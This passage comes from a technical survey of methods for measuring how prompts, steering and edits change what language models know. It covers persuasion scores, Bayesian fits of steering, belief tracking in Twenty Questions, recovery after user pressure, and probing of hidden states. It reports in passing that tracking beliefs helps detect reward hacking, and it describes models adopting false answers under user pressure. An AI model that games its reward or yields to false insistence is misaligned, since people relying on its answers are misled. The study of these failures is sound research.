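$$\sum_c p(c)\,D\big(p(A\mid c,q)\,\big\|\,p_0\big) = I(C;A\mid q) + D\big(p(A\mid q)\,\big\|\,p_0\big)$$

In the table, this is 0.40 = 0.19 + 0.21. Susceptibility leaves out the last term, which is the shift that the contexts have in common, so it measures how much the *choice* of context matters. To measure the effect of one context, a researcher should compare it with the bare question or with an irrelevant text of the same length.

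### What the scores found

Du and colleagues took 122 relations, such as a country's capital or a person's birthplace, from YAGO, a large database of facts. For each relation they collected 100 entities, half of them real and half invented by GPT-4, and 600 contexts. A third of the contexts made a plain statement ("The capital of Slovenia is Oz"), a third made it more assertively ("definitely"), and a third negated it. They asked six Pythia models, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, two open questions and two yes–no questions about each entity. To save computation, they used next-token probabilities instead of the probabilities of whole answers, which can make the result less precise when two answers begin with the same token.

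Each entity appeared in only six of the 600 contexts, so the average answer was close to the answer after an irrelevant sentence. That average is a reasonable baseline for the persuasion score, but having so few relevant contexts limits what susceptibility can show. No persuasion score can exceed $-\log p(c)$, because the average includes the answer given that same context. With 600 equally weighted contexts, the maximum is 6.4 nats, so the six relevant contexts can add at most $\tfrac{6}{600}\times 6.4 = 0.064$ nats to the susceptibility. Any susceptibility well above that comes mainly from sentences about other entities.

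Contexts that mentioned the entity in the question were significantly more persuasive than those that did not for 95–100% of open questions and 83–100% of yes–no questions, depending on the model. Assertive wording made a consistent difference only for yes–no questions. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, negated statements often scored differently from plain ones, sometimes higher and sometimes lower.

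The researchers also expected models to be less susceptible when asked about familiar entities. In the same model, susceptibility was significantly lower for real entities than for invented ones on 73 of the 122 open questions and 61 of the 122 yes–no questions. Susceptibility also fell as the entity and its answer appeared together more often in the training data, but the correlation was weak (−0.23).

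Liu, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Computing Susceptibility to Context in Language Models*, did not find this effect of familiarity. They estimated susceptibility about 70 times faster by calculating how sharply the answer distribution responds to tiny changes in the vectors that represent the question. By this estimate, well-known entities were as susceptible as rarer ones, and large models as susceptible as small ones. The disagreement may come from the approximation, because adding a whole sentence of context is a larger change than the method assumes, and the method uses the bare question as its baseline. For an instruction-tuned Llama 3 model, the fast estimate's correlation with the original score was 0.51 on open questions and 0.38 on yes–no questions. Neither study settles whether familiarity protects a fact from misleading context.

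### A score without a direction

The persuasion score did poorly on a basic check. Du and colleagues compared contexts that made the 6.9-billion-parameter model give the context's answer with contexts that left its original answer in place. The contexts that changed the answer should score higher, but they scored significantly higher for only 59% of open questions and 34% of yes–no questions.

Du and colleagues suspect that the models favour the tokens "Yes" and "No" for reasons unrelated to the facts. The formula probably contributes too, because KL divergence doesn't distinguish between changing a model's answer and reinforcing it. The original answer to every yes–no question was "Yes", and some contexts may have raised its probability. Suppose the average probability of "Yes" is 0.6. A context that raises it to 0.95 has a persuasion score of 0.48 bits, while one that lowers it to 0.4,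 making "No" the most probable answer, scores only 0.12 bits.

Nguyen and colleagues address this with a *targeted* persuasion score, which measures how much closer the context brings the model to an answer named in advance. The distance they use is the Wasserstein distance, the least total cost of turning one distribution into another when moving probability between answers has a set cost. With a single target answer $a^*$ and all other answers treated alike, the score reduces to a difference in probability:

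$$p(a^*\mid c,q) - p_0(a^*)$$

In the example above, with Sydney as the target, the false sentence about Australia scores 0.5 and the Peru sentence scores 0. This version also avoids the problem with the average, because its baseline is the answer without context.

The score can reflect the order of the answers. For film ratings from 0 to 9, Nguyen and colleagues weight the probability moved from one rating to another by the distance between the two ratings divided by 9. If the target is 9 and the model always gives a rating, the score is the rise in the average rating divided by 9. They gave Qwen 2.5 models nine positive reviews and one negative review of the same film, and moved the negative one through all ten positions. The negative review had more influence at the beginning or end than in the middle, a pattern that the models' most probable ratings did not reveal. The method needs a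 finite list of possible answers, so it suits ratings and multiple choice better than free text.

### Steering and examples on one scale

A prompt can also contain many examples that all point the same way. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, first released in November 2025, propose a formula for the combined effect of such examples and of steering. They start from Bayes' rule. Let $C$ be a concept, such as a particular personality that the model might adopt, and $\bar C$ its absence. After a prompt $x$, the log-odds of the concept are

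$$\log\frac{p(C\mid x)}{p(\bar C\mid x)} = \log\frac{p(C)}{p(\bar C)} + \log\frac{p(x\mid C)}{p(x\mid\bar C)}$$

The first term on the right is the prior, or how strongly the model favours the concept before it sees any examples. The second is the evidence in the prompt. If each of $N$ examples fits the concept equally well, an ideal reasoner's evidence should grow in proportion to $N$. Earlier experiments found that additional examples help language models less and less, so the formula uses $\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$ instead.

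Steering adds $m$ times a chosen vector to the hidden states. If the log-odds depend linearly on how far the hidden state lies along that vector, steering adds the same amount, $a\,m$, whatever the prompt contains. Bigelow and colleagues therefore treat it as a change to the prior. The complete formula is

$$\text{log-odds} = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

where $b$ is the prior without steering, and the researchers fit $a$, $b$, $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ to the model's answers. It leads to three predictions:

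1. The probability of an answer that fits the concept follows an S-shaped curve as $N^{1-\alpha}$ grows.
2. It also follows an S-shaped curve as the steering gets stronger.
3. The two effects add up in log-odds, so steering changes the number of examples needed to reach a probability of 1/2 in a predictable way:

$$N^*(m) = \left[-\frac{a\,m+b}{\gamma}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

For example, let $b=-4$ (in natural logarithms), $\gamma=1$ and $\alpha=\tfrac12$. Without steering, the model needs 16 examples to reach a probability of 1/2. Steering that adds 1 to the log-odds reduces this to 9. With no examples in the prompt, the same steering raises the probability only from 1.8% to 4.7%, but with 16 examples the probability rises from 50% to 73%. Testing steering only on short prompts could therefore miss most of its effect on long ones.

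In the main experiments, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was asked whether it would make various statements, after up to 128 examples of answers that fit a personality such as psychopathy or narcissism. The formula's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. For the number of examples at the crossover, the correlation was 0.97. The overall fit was about as good in Qwen, Gemma and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. It was weaker (0.87) for traits the models already favoured, such as an interest in science.

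The formula has limits. Strong steering pushed the probability back toward 1/2, even after many examples. In another model, phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. The formula also fits averages over many prompts better than individual responses.

### Whether a Bayesian fit shows belief

The close fit is good evidence that moderate steering and examples have additive effects on the log-odds, but much weaker evidence that the model holds beliefs and updates them by Bayes' rule. The equation is also an ordinary logistic regression with two inputs, $m$ and $N^{1-\alpha}$. A softmax over two answers turns any steady shift in their logits into an S-shaped curve in probability, so a mechanism that only shifted the logits would also produce the first two results.

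The data also can't show that steering changes the *prior* while examples supply *evidence*. Only the sum affects the answer, so calling the steering term evidence would give the same predictions. The researchers didn't measure the prior independently, since $b$ is one of the fitted numbers. They also added a discount on additional examples, which the simple Bayesian learner they started with doesn't have, to match behaviour that others had already observed.

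Bigelow and colleagues assume that the probability of an answer that fits the concept equals the model's belief in the concept. But after reading 50 answers by a narcissist, a model may give a 51st because it is continuing the pattern, without accepting anything as true about itself or the world. To distinguish belief from imitation, a researcher would need to test whether the change carries over to tasks that look nothing like the examples. The formula is still useful for predicting when behaviour will change, whether or not this probability measures belief.

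### Following the truth through Twenty Questions

In the game Twenty Questions, each turn adds a question and an answer to the context, and each answer should help the player. *Measuring Belief Updates in Curious Agents* (2025) tracks the log-probability of the secret word from turn to turn to check whether a model uses the answers.

Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, spell out a version of the method. After each turn, they append the words "Is the secret" and record the probability $b_t$ that the model gives to the true word. The change in belief is

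$$\log\frac{b_t}{b_{t-1}}$$

which is the fall in the surprisal of the truth. For a player that follows Bayes' rule, a truthful reply can never make the true word less probable, because the true word makes that reply certain. If the player has put a quarter of its probability on animals and learns that the secret is an animal, the probability of the true word should quadruple, a gain of 2 bits. A fall after a truthful reply means that the model has not updated coherently, at least as measured by this wording.

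The 2025 study found that recent Qwen3 models struggled to update their beliefs, even after controlling for question quality, but that fine-tuning taught them to do so coherently. Auzina and colleagues report a more favourable result for Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. As these models read games played by the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2, the probability they assigned to the secret word rose steadily on average, and faster in games that DeepSeek won. The two findings may be compatible, since the average can rise steadily even if updates in individual games are erratic.

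Auzina and colleagues also used the change in belief as a reward in training. The 4-billion-parameter model then won 33.7% of its games, compared with 24.4% for one trained only on whether it won, which suggests that the measure captures something useful for play. The smaller model also improved, from 16.5% to 24.8%, but with no visible difference in how fast its beliefs changed, so better play doesn't always show up in the probability a model gives to the truth.

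The 2025 study found that tracking beliefs helps to detect *reward hacking*, in which a model earns its reward without doing the task as intended. A model that keeps winning while it still gives the secret word a low probability would be an obvious case to investigate.

### Taking the context away

Context can also push a model away from a fact it knows. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, tested what happens after that. They kept only questions that a model answered correctly when each was worded in two ways. A simulated user then contradicted the model, asserted a particular wrong answer, insisted on it and finally appealed to authority. As soon as the model explicitly adopted the wrong answer, they saved the conversation and ran each later test on a separate copy, so that one test could not affect another.

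A model that adopts a false answer does not always keep it. Llama 3.2 3B adopted the false answer on 95.8% of its questions, and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model did so on 92.5%. When asked again in the same conversation, DeepSeek returned to the right answer in all 62 cases, but Llama did so in only 24 of 300. The two models were tested on different questions, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

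In a more tightly controlled follow-up, the researchers took 46 of Llama's failures and varied only the conversation before the final question:

| Conversation before the final question | Right answers out of 46 |
|---|---|
| Full history, including the pressure | 16 |
| Original question and the model's correct answer | 32 |
| Original question and a neutral acknowledgement | 42 |
| None | 41 |

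Llama's difference between 16 and 42 remained significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, but the corresponding differences for the Qwen and DeepSeek models did not. The figure of 16 is uncertain, because an earlier run with the full history, under slightly different conditions, produced only 7 right answers.

Models that answered wrongly under the full history did not always still endorse the false claim. In an earlier set of 126 cases from five models, 68 responses were right, 20 repeated the false claim, 36 hedged or declined to answer, and 2 gave some other answer. Accuracy alone would not distinguish the last three groups.

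*Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026) measures how far pressure from a user moves a model's answers to multiple-choice questions. It takes the probability of the wrong answer that the user promoted and subtracts that answer's probability in a conversation without pressure. In one small Qwen model, the wrong answer's probability averaged 0.09 without pressure and 0.93 under it. It was still 0.73 after the user asked the model to ignore the earlier claims.

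In tests of seven models on two sets of questions (14 combinations), asking the model to start afresh, retracting the claim, and having the model check its answer each restored the original behaviour in only 2 or 3 combinations. Replacing the conversation with a neutral summary restored it in 11, and removing the conversation restored it in all 14. In the five combinations where the pressure had left the largest effect, deleting all but the mildest pressure only reduced the excess probability of the wrong answer from 0.462 to 0.278, while deleting all the pressure reduced it to 0.001.

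### What reversibility reveals about stored knowledge

The perfect result from removing the conversation is almost guaranteed, because the weights never changed. Recovery in a new conversation therefore confirms that the prompt caused the error, but it doesn't show how firmly the model had stored the fact. The same is true of system prompts that assert false facts.

The failures to recover are more informative because they show that a fact can remain in the weights while the model keeps answering as if the fact were gone, even after an explicit retraction. A researcher who saw only Llama's 16 right answers out of 46 might conclude that the model had forgotten most of these facts, although it could still produce nearly all of them in a different conversation. Each question put to an edited or fine-tuned model should therefore start a new conversation. Otherwise an early wrong answer may influence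 later ones and make the damage look greater than it is.

When Shnaidman left the pressure in place but added trusted evidence, accuracy rose from 36.8% to 92.9%. The evidence came from the test's reference answers, so the model could have copied the answer from the prompt. The result shows that good evidence can outweigh false claims, but not that the model recovered the fact from its weights. In the experiments of Dutta and colleagues, the neutral conversation did not contain the right answer, so the model's return to it is much better evidence of stored knowledge.

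Clearing the context deletes good information along with bad, so it is not a safe general remedy. Dutta and colleagues tried a policy that asked the question again in two new conversations whenever a model changed its answer, and kept an answer only if both agreed. The policy reduced persistent false answers from 2 in 200 to none. In a separate test where the user's corrections were true, it reduced right answers from 163 in 200 to none.

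Deleting a message can't undo an edit to the weights. Restoring the original weights can, but it reveals as little about the edited model as an empty conversation reveals about a misled one. A researcher can learn more by testing whether the edited model can still produce the old fact from a prompt that doesn't contain it. If it can, the edit has not removed the fact. A failure is harder to interpret, because the fact may be gone or only suppressed.

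## Measuring what hidden states say about a fact

An edited model that no longer gives the old answer may still encode it in its hidden states. Mutual information between a hidden state and the fact can't reliably show this, because in a language model it is nearly always at its maximum, whether or not the model has learned the fact. It measures any dependence between the two, including one that never affects the answer.

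### Why mutual information is too generous

Let $X$ be a prompt that names a country, $R$ the hidden state that the model computes from it, and $Y$ the country's capital. By the *data-processing inequality*, no computation on the prompt can create information about the capital:

$$I(Y;R)\le I(Y;X)$$

A reversible computation doesn't destroy information, however badly it scrambles the prompt. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an intercepted message. The encrypted text has the same mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it.

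Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, concluded that if no two sentences produce the same hidden states in BERT, those states contain exactly as much information about a word's part of speech as the sentence itself. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, have since proved a similar property for models that predict the next token. With probability one over the random starting weights, different prompts produce different hidden states at the last token, and training preserves this. They found no exceptions in billions of comparisons across six models. They also reconstructed prompts exactly by trying tokens at each position until the hidden state matched, but this method needs the states at every position. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026)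 adds that models are invertible only over a restricted set of inputs, since a transformer's components can map different vectors to the same result.

The hidden state identifies the prompt, the prompt names the country, and the country determines the capital. An unlimited decoder can therefore recover the capital from the hidden state, so the mutual information between hidden states and capitals equals the full entropy of the capitals. This is true of the original model, a model that has lost the facts, and an untrained model with random weights. In the last two cases, the knowledge of which capital belongs to which country comes entirely from the decoder.

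The problem arises because mutual information assumes a reader who already knows the true distribution, which here means every capital. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021) instead measures what a learner can extract after a limited number of labelled examples. This measure can be negative. With very few examples, BERT's long vectors made the learner overfit and do worse than it would have with a simple categorical distribution.

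### Usable information

Xu and colleagues restrict the decoder instead. They choose a family $\mathcal V$ of permitted decoders, such as all linear probes, and define *usable information* as

$$I_{\mathcal V}(R\to Y) = \underbrace{\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\big[-\log_2 f[\varnothing](y)\big]}_{H_{\mathcal V}(Y)} \;-\; \underbrace{\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\big[-\log_2 f[r](y)\big]}_{H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid R)}$$

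Here $f[r](y)$ is the probability that decoder $f$ assigns to the label $y$ given the hidden state $r$, $\varnothing$ means that the decoder gets no hidden state, and $\inf$ is the lowest value that any decoder in the family can reach or approach. Both terms are average surprisals, so usable information is how many bits the hidden state removes from the average surprisal of the correct label for the best decoder in the family. It can't be negative, because the family must include decoders that ignore the state. If the family contains every possible function, usable information equals ordinary mutual information.

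Suppose a hidden state consists of two independent numbers, each 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the capital is town A when they match and town B when they differ. A linear probe can do no better than give each town a probability of 1/2, for an average surprisal of 1 bit, so the linearly usable information is 0. A decoder that can multiply the two numbers extracts the full bit. If the model's next layer multiplies them, a linear probe on that layer also extracts 1 bit, although the mutual information hasn't changed. Processing can therefore create usable information.

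An intervention could leave a fact in the hidden states but rearrange them so that no linear probe can read it. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the general point that a highly nonlinear encoding can have high total information and low usable information. A report that "the information fell to zero" is therefore incomplete unless it names the family of decoders used.

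Usable information can also be measured for a single fact. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (Frey and Ethayarajh, 2026) uses this version to measure how much product listings reveal about the choices of AI agents. The value is the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the best decoder with access to the input gives to the right label, minus the same logarithm for the best decoder without the input. If a probe raises the probability of the right town for a country from 0.5 to 0.8, the value for that country is 0.68 bits. If it lowers the probability to 0.2, the value is −1.32 bits. A researcher could use these values to see which facts could still be decoded after an intervention, but the value for one country also depends on the set of countries used to train the decoders.

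### Subtracting what a baseline reveals

Some capitals are easy to guess from the country's name, as with Guatemala City or Kuwait City. A probe can use the name to predict the capital even if the model has never learned it. The usual remedy is to train one probe on the hidden state and another on a baseline, such as the vector for the name before any layer has processed it, and subtract the baseline probe's score from the first probe's score.

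That subtraction can give a negative result even when the hidden state contains information that the name doesn't. For example, in a two-answer task, the name might determine the answer for 40% of countries, and the hidden state only for a different 20%. The baseline then provides 0.4 bits and the hidden state 0.2, so the difference is −0.2 bits.

*Conditional probing*, which Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, introduced, gives the baseline $B$ to both probes:

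$$I_{\mathcal V}(R\to Y\mid B) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid B) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid B,R)$$

One probe takes as input the baseline joined to a vector of zeros, and the other takes the baseline joined to the hidden state. In the example, the first probe extracts 0.4 bits and the second extracts 0.6, so the hidden state adds 0.2 bits to what the name provides.

The choice of method changed the results in ELMo, an older language model with two layers above its word vectors. Information about parts of speech fell from 0.20 bits in the lower layer to 0.16 in the upper one when measured by simple subtraction, but only from 0.22 to 0.20 when measured by conditional probing. In another model, RoBERTa, the apparent decay of this information in later layers came only from the part that the word vectors already supplied. A researcher who compares layers before and after an intervention could make the same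 mistake with facts, concluding that information about a country's capital has been lost when only information about the country's name has faded.

### From a probe's loss to a number of bits

A measurement for an intervention can follow these steps:

1. Divide the facts into training, development and test sets so that no country appears in more than one.
2. Run the same prompts through the original and the changed model, and save the hidden states from every layer at the same token.
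3. Choose the probe family in advance. A linear probe tests for information that is easy to read, and a small neural network can check for information that the intervention has scrambled.
4. Train a probe on each layer and use the development facts to choose the layer. Choosing the best of 36 layers on the test facts would inflate the score.
5. Train the same kind of probe on controls, including the baseline alone, shuffled labels and, where one exists, a retrained reference.
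6. Compute the average surprisal of the right label on the test facts, convert it to bits, and subtract it from the entropy of the labels.

Most software reports the loss in nats. Two equally common labels have 1 bit of entropy, so a test loss of 0.30 nats (0.43 bits) leaves 0.57 bits of information.

The result is a lower bound on the mutual information. Let $q(y\mid r)$ be the probe's prediction and $p(y\mid r)$ the true probability. As Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues show, the probe's expected loss splits into two parts:

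$$\mathbb E\big[-\log_2 q(y\mid r)\big] = H(Y\mid R) + \mathbb E\, D\big(p(\cdot\mid r)\,\big\|\,q(\cdot\mid r)\big)$$

The KL divergence can't be negative, so the loss is at least $H(Y\mid R)$, and

$$I(Y;R) \ge H(Y) - \mathbb E\big[-\log_2 q(y\mid r)\big]$$

A better probe has a smaller divergence and gives a tighter bound.

Papers often report only a probe's error rate $e$. With two possible answers, this is enough for a bound. Treat the probe's choice as a prediction that gives probability $1-e$ to the chosen answer and $e$ to the other. The right answer then has a surprisal of $-\log_2(1-e)$ in a share $1-e$ of cases and $-\log_2 e$ in the rest, so the average loss is

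$$h(e) = -(1-e)\log_2(1-e) - e\log_2 e$$

This is the entropy of the error rate. Putting it into the bound gives

$$I(Y;R)\ge H(Y)-h(e)$$

With balanced labels and a 10% error rate, the information is at least $1-0.469 = 0.53$ bits. The bound is lower when the labels are unbalanced. If 90% of them are A, a probe that always answers A also has a 10% error rate, but the labels' entropy is only 0.469 bits, so the bound is 0. Sampling error also makes the bound uncertain. On 100 test facts, the usual 95% interval around a 10% error rate extends to about 16%, where the bound with balanced labels is 0.37 bits.

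The difference between two lower bounds doesn't show how much information an intervention removed. If probes establish at least 0.8 bits in the original model and at least 0.3 in the changed one, a better probe might still extract 0.8 bits from both. The results do support the claim that the information usable by this family of probes fell by about 0.5 bits, provided that both probes had enough training data to come close to the best in the family. A probe that performs at chance gives a lower bound of 0, which holds for any hidden state and so doesn't show that the information is absent.

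### Probes that learn the task themselves

A probe may succeed because of what it learned in training. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) introduced *control tasks*, which test for this by giving the inputs random labels. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still gives this definition as standard.

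Control tasks can mislead too. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that works by prompting the model scored 74.48% on randomly chosen parts of speech, less than 20 points below its score on the real ones. By selectivity, the gap between those two scores, it was the worst probe in the study, although other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. Each word always had the same random label, so a capable probe can learn the labels from hidden states that identify the word.

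Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues reject the distinction between reading a property and learning the task, and recommend the best available probe, however complex. Their argument is sound if the goal is to measure mutual information, but not if it is to judge an intervention, because a powerful enough probe that has learned the capitals itself will succeed on any model. Facts allow a stricter test than parts of speech do. Memorising the capitals of 100 countries doesn't give a probe the capital of the 101st, so separating the countries in step 1 already rules out most memorising. General patterns, such as the typical sound of place names in a region, can still help the probe.

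Shuffling labels within groups controls for patterns of this kind. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a model's written reasoning would recover the right answer. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position and retrained the probes. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1, the real probes beat these controls by about 0.28 on average in a Llama model and about 0.26 in a Qwen model. For capitals, the equivalent would be to shuffle labels within each region.

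### Estimators that fail in high dimensions

Other methods try to estimate mutual information directly, without choosing a small set of labels, but their guarantees are poor for hidden states, which have thousands of dimensions. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018) proves that, without assumptions about the distribution, no method can establish a high-confidence lower bound much above the logarithm of the number of samples. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) points out that the number of samples therefore has to grow exponentially with the mutual information. Demonstrating 20 bits would take about a million examples. Xu and colleagues note that one popular estimator can't exceed the logarithm of its batch size, and that another's variance grows at least exponentially with the true mutual information. For usable information with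 a simple decoder family, by contrast, they prove that the error typically shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples.

These limits hardly affect a label with two values, which carries at most 1 bit. They matter more in work such as *What Has Been Enhanced in my Knowledge-Enhanced Language Model?* (Hou, Fu and Sachan, 2022), which compares models before and after facts from a large database are added. The paper defines the knowledge gained as the rise in mutual information between a model's hidden states and the database's network of linked facts. Linear probes gave such variable results that the difference between the two models' scores was uninformative. Hou and colleagues instead trained a network to turn the original model's states into the changed model's by passing information along the links between facts.

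By this measure, two methods of adding knowledge, ERNIE and K-Adapter, integrated fewer than 30% of the facts, and fewer than 0.01% of those about numbers and dates. The exact figures are only rough, because the researchers chose the threshold for integration by rule of thumb and the network's training maximises an estimated bound on mutual information. The finding that many facts were not integrated is better supported, because leaving out the facts classed as unintegrated didn't affect the models' performance.

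### Mutual information in the invented countries

In the example with the invented countries, the right town is equally likely to be A or B, so there is 1 bit to know. The original model's hidden state determines the right town, so it carries the whole bit. The model names the right town 90% of the time. Its errors are equally common for both towns, so the bound from the error rate holds with equality, and the named town carries $1-h(0.1)=0.53$ bits about the right one.

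| Model | Information in the hidden state | Information in the named town | In the hidden state, beyond the answer probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 bit | 0.53 bits | 0 |
| Rewording | 1 bit | 0.53 bits | 0 |
| Suppression | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| Removal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reversal | 1 bit | 0.53 bits | 0 |

Measuring the hidden states distinguishes suppression from removal. Accuracy, surprisal and KL divergence gave the two identical values because all three depend only on the model's answers. The value of 0 bits for removal assumes a decoder that has no list of capitals and has to generalise to countries outside its training set. A real hidden state would still identify the country, so an unlimited decoder with such a list would recover 1 bit after removal too.

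The last column applies conditional probing with the model's answer probabilities as the baseline. The original model gives town A a probability of 0.9 if it is the right town and 0.1 if it isn't, so the probabilities already identify the right town and the hidden state adds nothing. After suppression, the probabilities are always equal, so the hidden state adds the full bit, which is the only positive value in the column.

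The reversed model has the same figures as the original throughout, even though it names the right town only 10% of the time. Mutual information measures how strongly the model's answers depend on the right town, not whether they are correct, and that dependence is as strong as before, so it can't detect a reversed belief. A newly trained probe won't detect the reversal either, because it learns from the labels which states go with which town. Reporting accuracy next to mutual information solves this, because a model with 0.53 bits usually gives the right answer if its accuracy is 90% and the opposite answer if its accuracy is 10%.

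### Right answers that a model ranks first but never gives

In a real model, nobody can stipulate what the hidden states contain. The experiments by Gekhman and colleagues, described earlier, come closest to measuring the gap between the table's first two columns, although they rank candidate answers instead of calculating bits. Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe mostly on questions the model could answer, pairing a right answer with a wrong one, both sampled from that model. The probe therefore had to learn how the hidden states differ between right and wrong answers, on facts the model probably knew.

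For 56% of the test questions, all of the model's 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. The researchers then added the right answer to the list by hand, which is how they found the 9% of questions, mentioned earlier, where the probe ranked first an answer that the model never gave. Under a stricter definition, which also required the model to give the added answer a probability below 0.01, the figure was 7.2%. The gap shows up when a single answer has to be chosen for each question:

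| How the answer was chosen | Right answers, average of three models |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 21.2% |
| Most probable of the sampled answers | 22.3% |
| Sampled answer that the probe ranked highest | 23.7% |
| The same, with the right answer added if missing | 32.0% |
| Perfect choice among the sampled answers | 44.3% |

When choosing among the sampled answers, the probe does only slightly better than the model's own choice, but it does much better when the right answer is on the list. On the extra questions it then gets right, the model had trouble producing the answer, not recognising it. The probe still misses many right answers. In the last row, the samples contained a right answer almost twice as often as the probe picked one.

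Part of this hidden knowledge is available without a probe. The researchers also asked each model whether a candidate answer was true, and used the probability of "True" as a score. This score beat the other output-based scores for every combination of model and subject, and it accounts for the small gap in Llama. A company that tests only whether its model generates an address should therefore also ask the model whether the address is correct. The counts of perfect rankings are fragile because one mistake by the language model that judged the answers can make a perfect ranking count as imperfect, or the reverse.

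### Information present and information used

If an intervention is said to have removed a fact, the question is whether the hidden states still contain it, even if the model doesn't use it. Showing that a correction succeeded requires evidence about what information the model uses, which a probe alone can't provide. Researchers can test this by deleting or changing the information in the hidden states and seeing whether the model's answers change.

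In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022), Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues tested BERT on a task that requires knowing whether a noun is singular or plural. BERT has to fill the gap in "The boy that holds the keys ... to the movies" with "goes" rather than "go". Linear probes could extract nearly all the information about number from the noun's hidden state at every layer. The researchers then deleted the direction that a probe used, trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated this until no linear probe worked.

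Deleting grammatical number from the noun's hidden state damaged BERT's answers up to layer 8 and had no effect after that. By then the information had passed to other words, mostly through intermediate ones, and the copy in the noun's hidden state was still readable but no longer affected the answers. The choice of direction mattered as much as the layer. Deleting directions learned from verbs did no harm when applied to nouns. Probes trained on nouns and verbs together also extracted nearly all the information, but deleting their directions at the verb's position had little effect.

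In *From Parameters to Answers*, Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on facts rather than grammatical number. They asked Qwen 2.5 3B questions such as "Which continent is Kenya located in?", recorded the hidden state at the end of the question in each of the model's 36 layers, and separated two components of it. They fitted the *content* component, which represents the continent, to the average hidden states for countries in Africa, Asia and Europe. The *request* component represents which country the question is about. For a pair such as Kenya and China, it is the difference between the two countries' hidden states after removing the content component and a direction linked to choosing between listed items.

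They built each request direction from one wording of the question and tested it on two others, using 24 new pairs of countries. The directions identified the right country in all 96 questions at every layer, including the first. This test was fairly easy because the prompt contains the country's name, which the hidden state ought to reflect, and because each direction came from the same two countries it had to tell apart.

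The researchers then moved the hidden state along the request direction, either to the midpoint between the two countries (deletion) or to the other country's side (reversal). They compared the damage with the worst of eight random changes of the same size. Both changes had a detectable effect on the answers only at layers 28 to 36, so for most of the model's depth the request was readable but its deletion made no measurable difference. The effect was largest at layer 32:

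| Change at layer 32 | Extra loss in the right continent's lead | Questions that switched to the other continent |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion of the request component | 2.4 | 0 of 96 |
| Reversal of the request component | 7.2 | 15 of 96 |
| Replacement of the whole hidden state | not measured against random changes | 96 of 96 |

The lead is the average log-probability per token of the right continent minus that of the other country's continent. A researcher who looked only at the chosen answers would have concluded that deletion had no effect.

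The content component developed gradually. It was closer to the right continent than to the other country's continent in 69.8% of questions at layer 21 and 96.9% at layer 28, and did not reach 100% until layer 33. By the two-answer bound, these rates correspond to at least 0.12, 0.80 and 1 bit. Deleting the component began to damage the answers at layer 27. Before that, the component already carried some information about the continent, but there was no sign that the answers depended on it.

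Wei and colleagues also predicted in advance that deleting the request at layer 32 would weaken the continent information at layer 36. Reversing the request clearly weakened it, but the interval for deletion's effect included zero. Intervening on the request can therefore steer which fact the model forms, but the experiment doesn't establish that this component is necessary in ordinary use.

In a further experiment, the prompt named two countries and asked about one of them. The answers of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models all depended on the content component through their late layers. To test whether this component was tied to particular words, the researchers took its change from "Africa" to "Asia" in questions answered with nouns and applied it to questions answered with adjectives. This shifted the answers from "African" toward "Asian" in all three models. When the prompt assigned an arbitrary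 code word to each continent, the change worked for only one of five sets of codes in Qwen and for none in the other two models. The component therefore represents more than one particular word, but it doesn't represent the continent in a way that works for every form of answer.

The same experiment shows why a failed deletion is weak evidence that a model does not use some information. In Qwen's last five layers, deleting a request direction shared by all the pairs did no more damage than random changes. Deleting a direction built for each pair reduced the lead by about 3 more than random changes did. Testing only the shared direction would have suggested that the late layers no longer use the request. But the pair-specific deletions were also about five times as large, so either their direction or their size could explain the difference. The evidence covers one kind of fact and small models.

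A deletion or steering test can also fail because of how the probe was trained. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) examined directions for people's birth years in Llama 2 7B. Probes trained without *regularization*, a penalty on large weights, tended to pick directions that predicted the year but didn't steer the model. Earlier work had already found a direction that changes the model's answers, so the fault lay with the probes. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a linear probe on the Minerva 7B model separated true from false premises with an accuracy of 0.77, but deleting its direction changed only 3 outputs, the same number as for an unrelated control. This shows that the probe's direction doesn't control the model's false statements, but another direction might.

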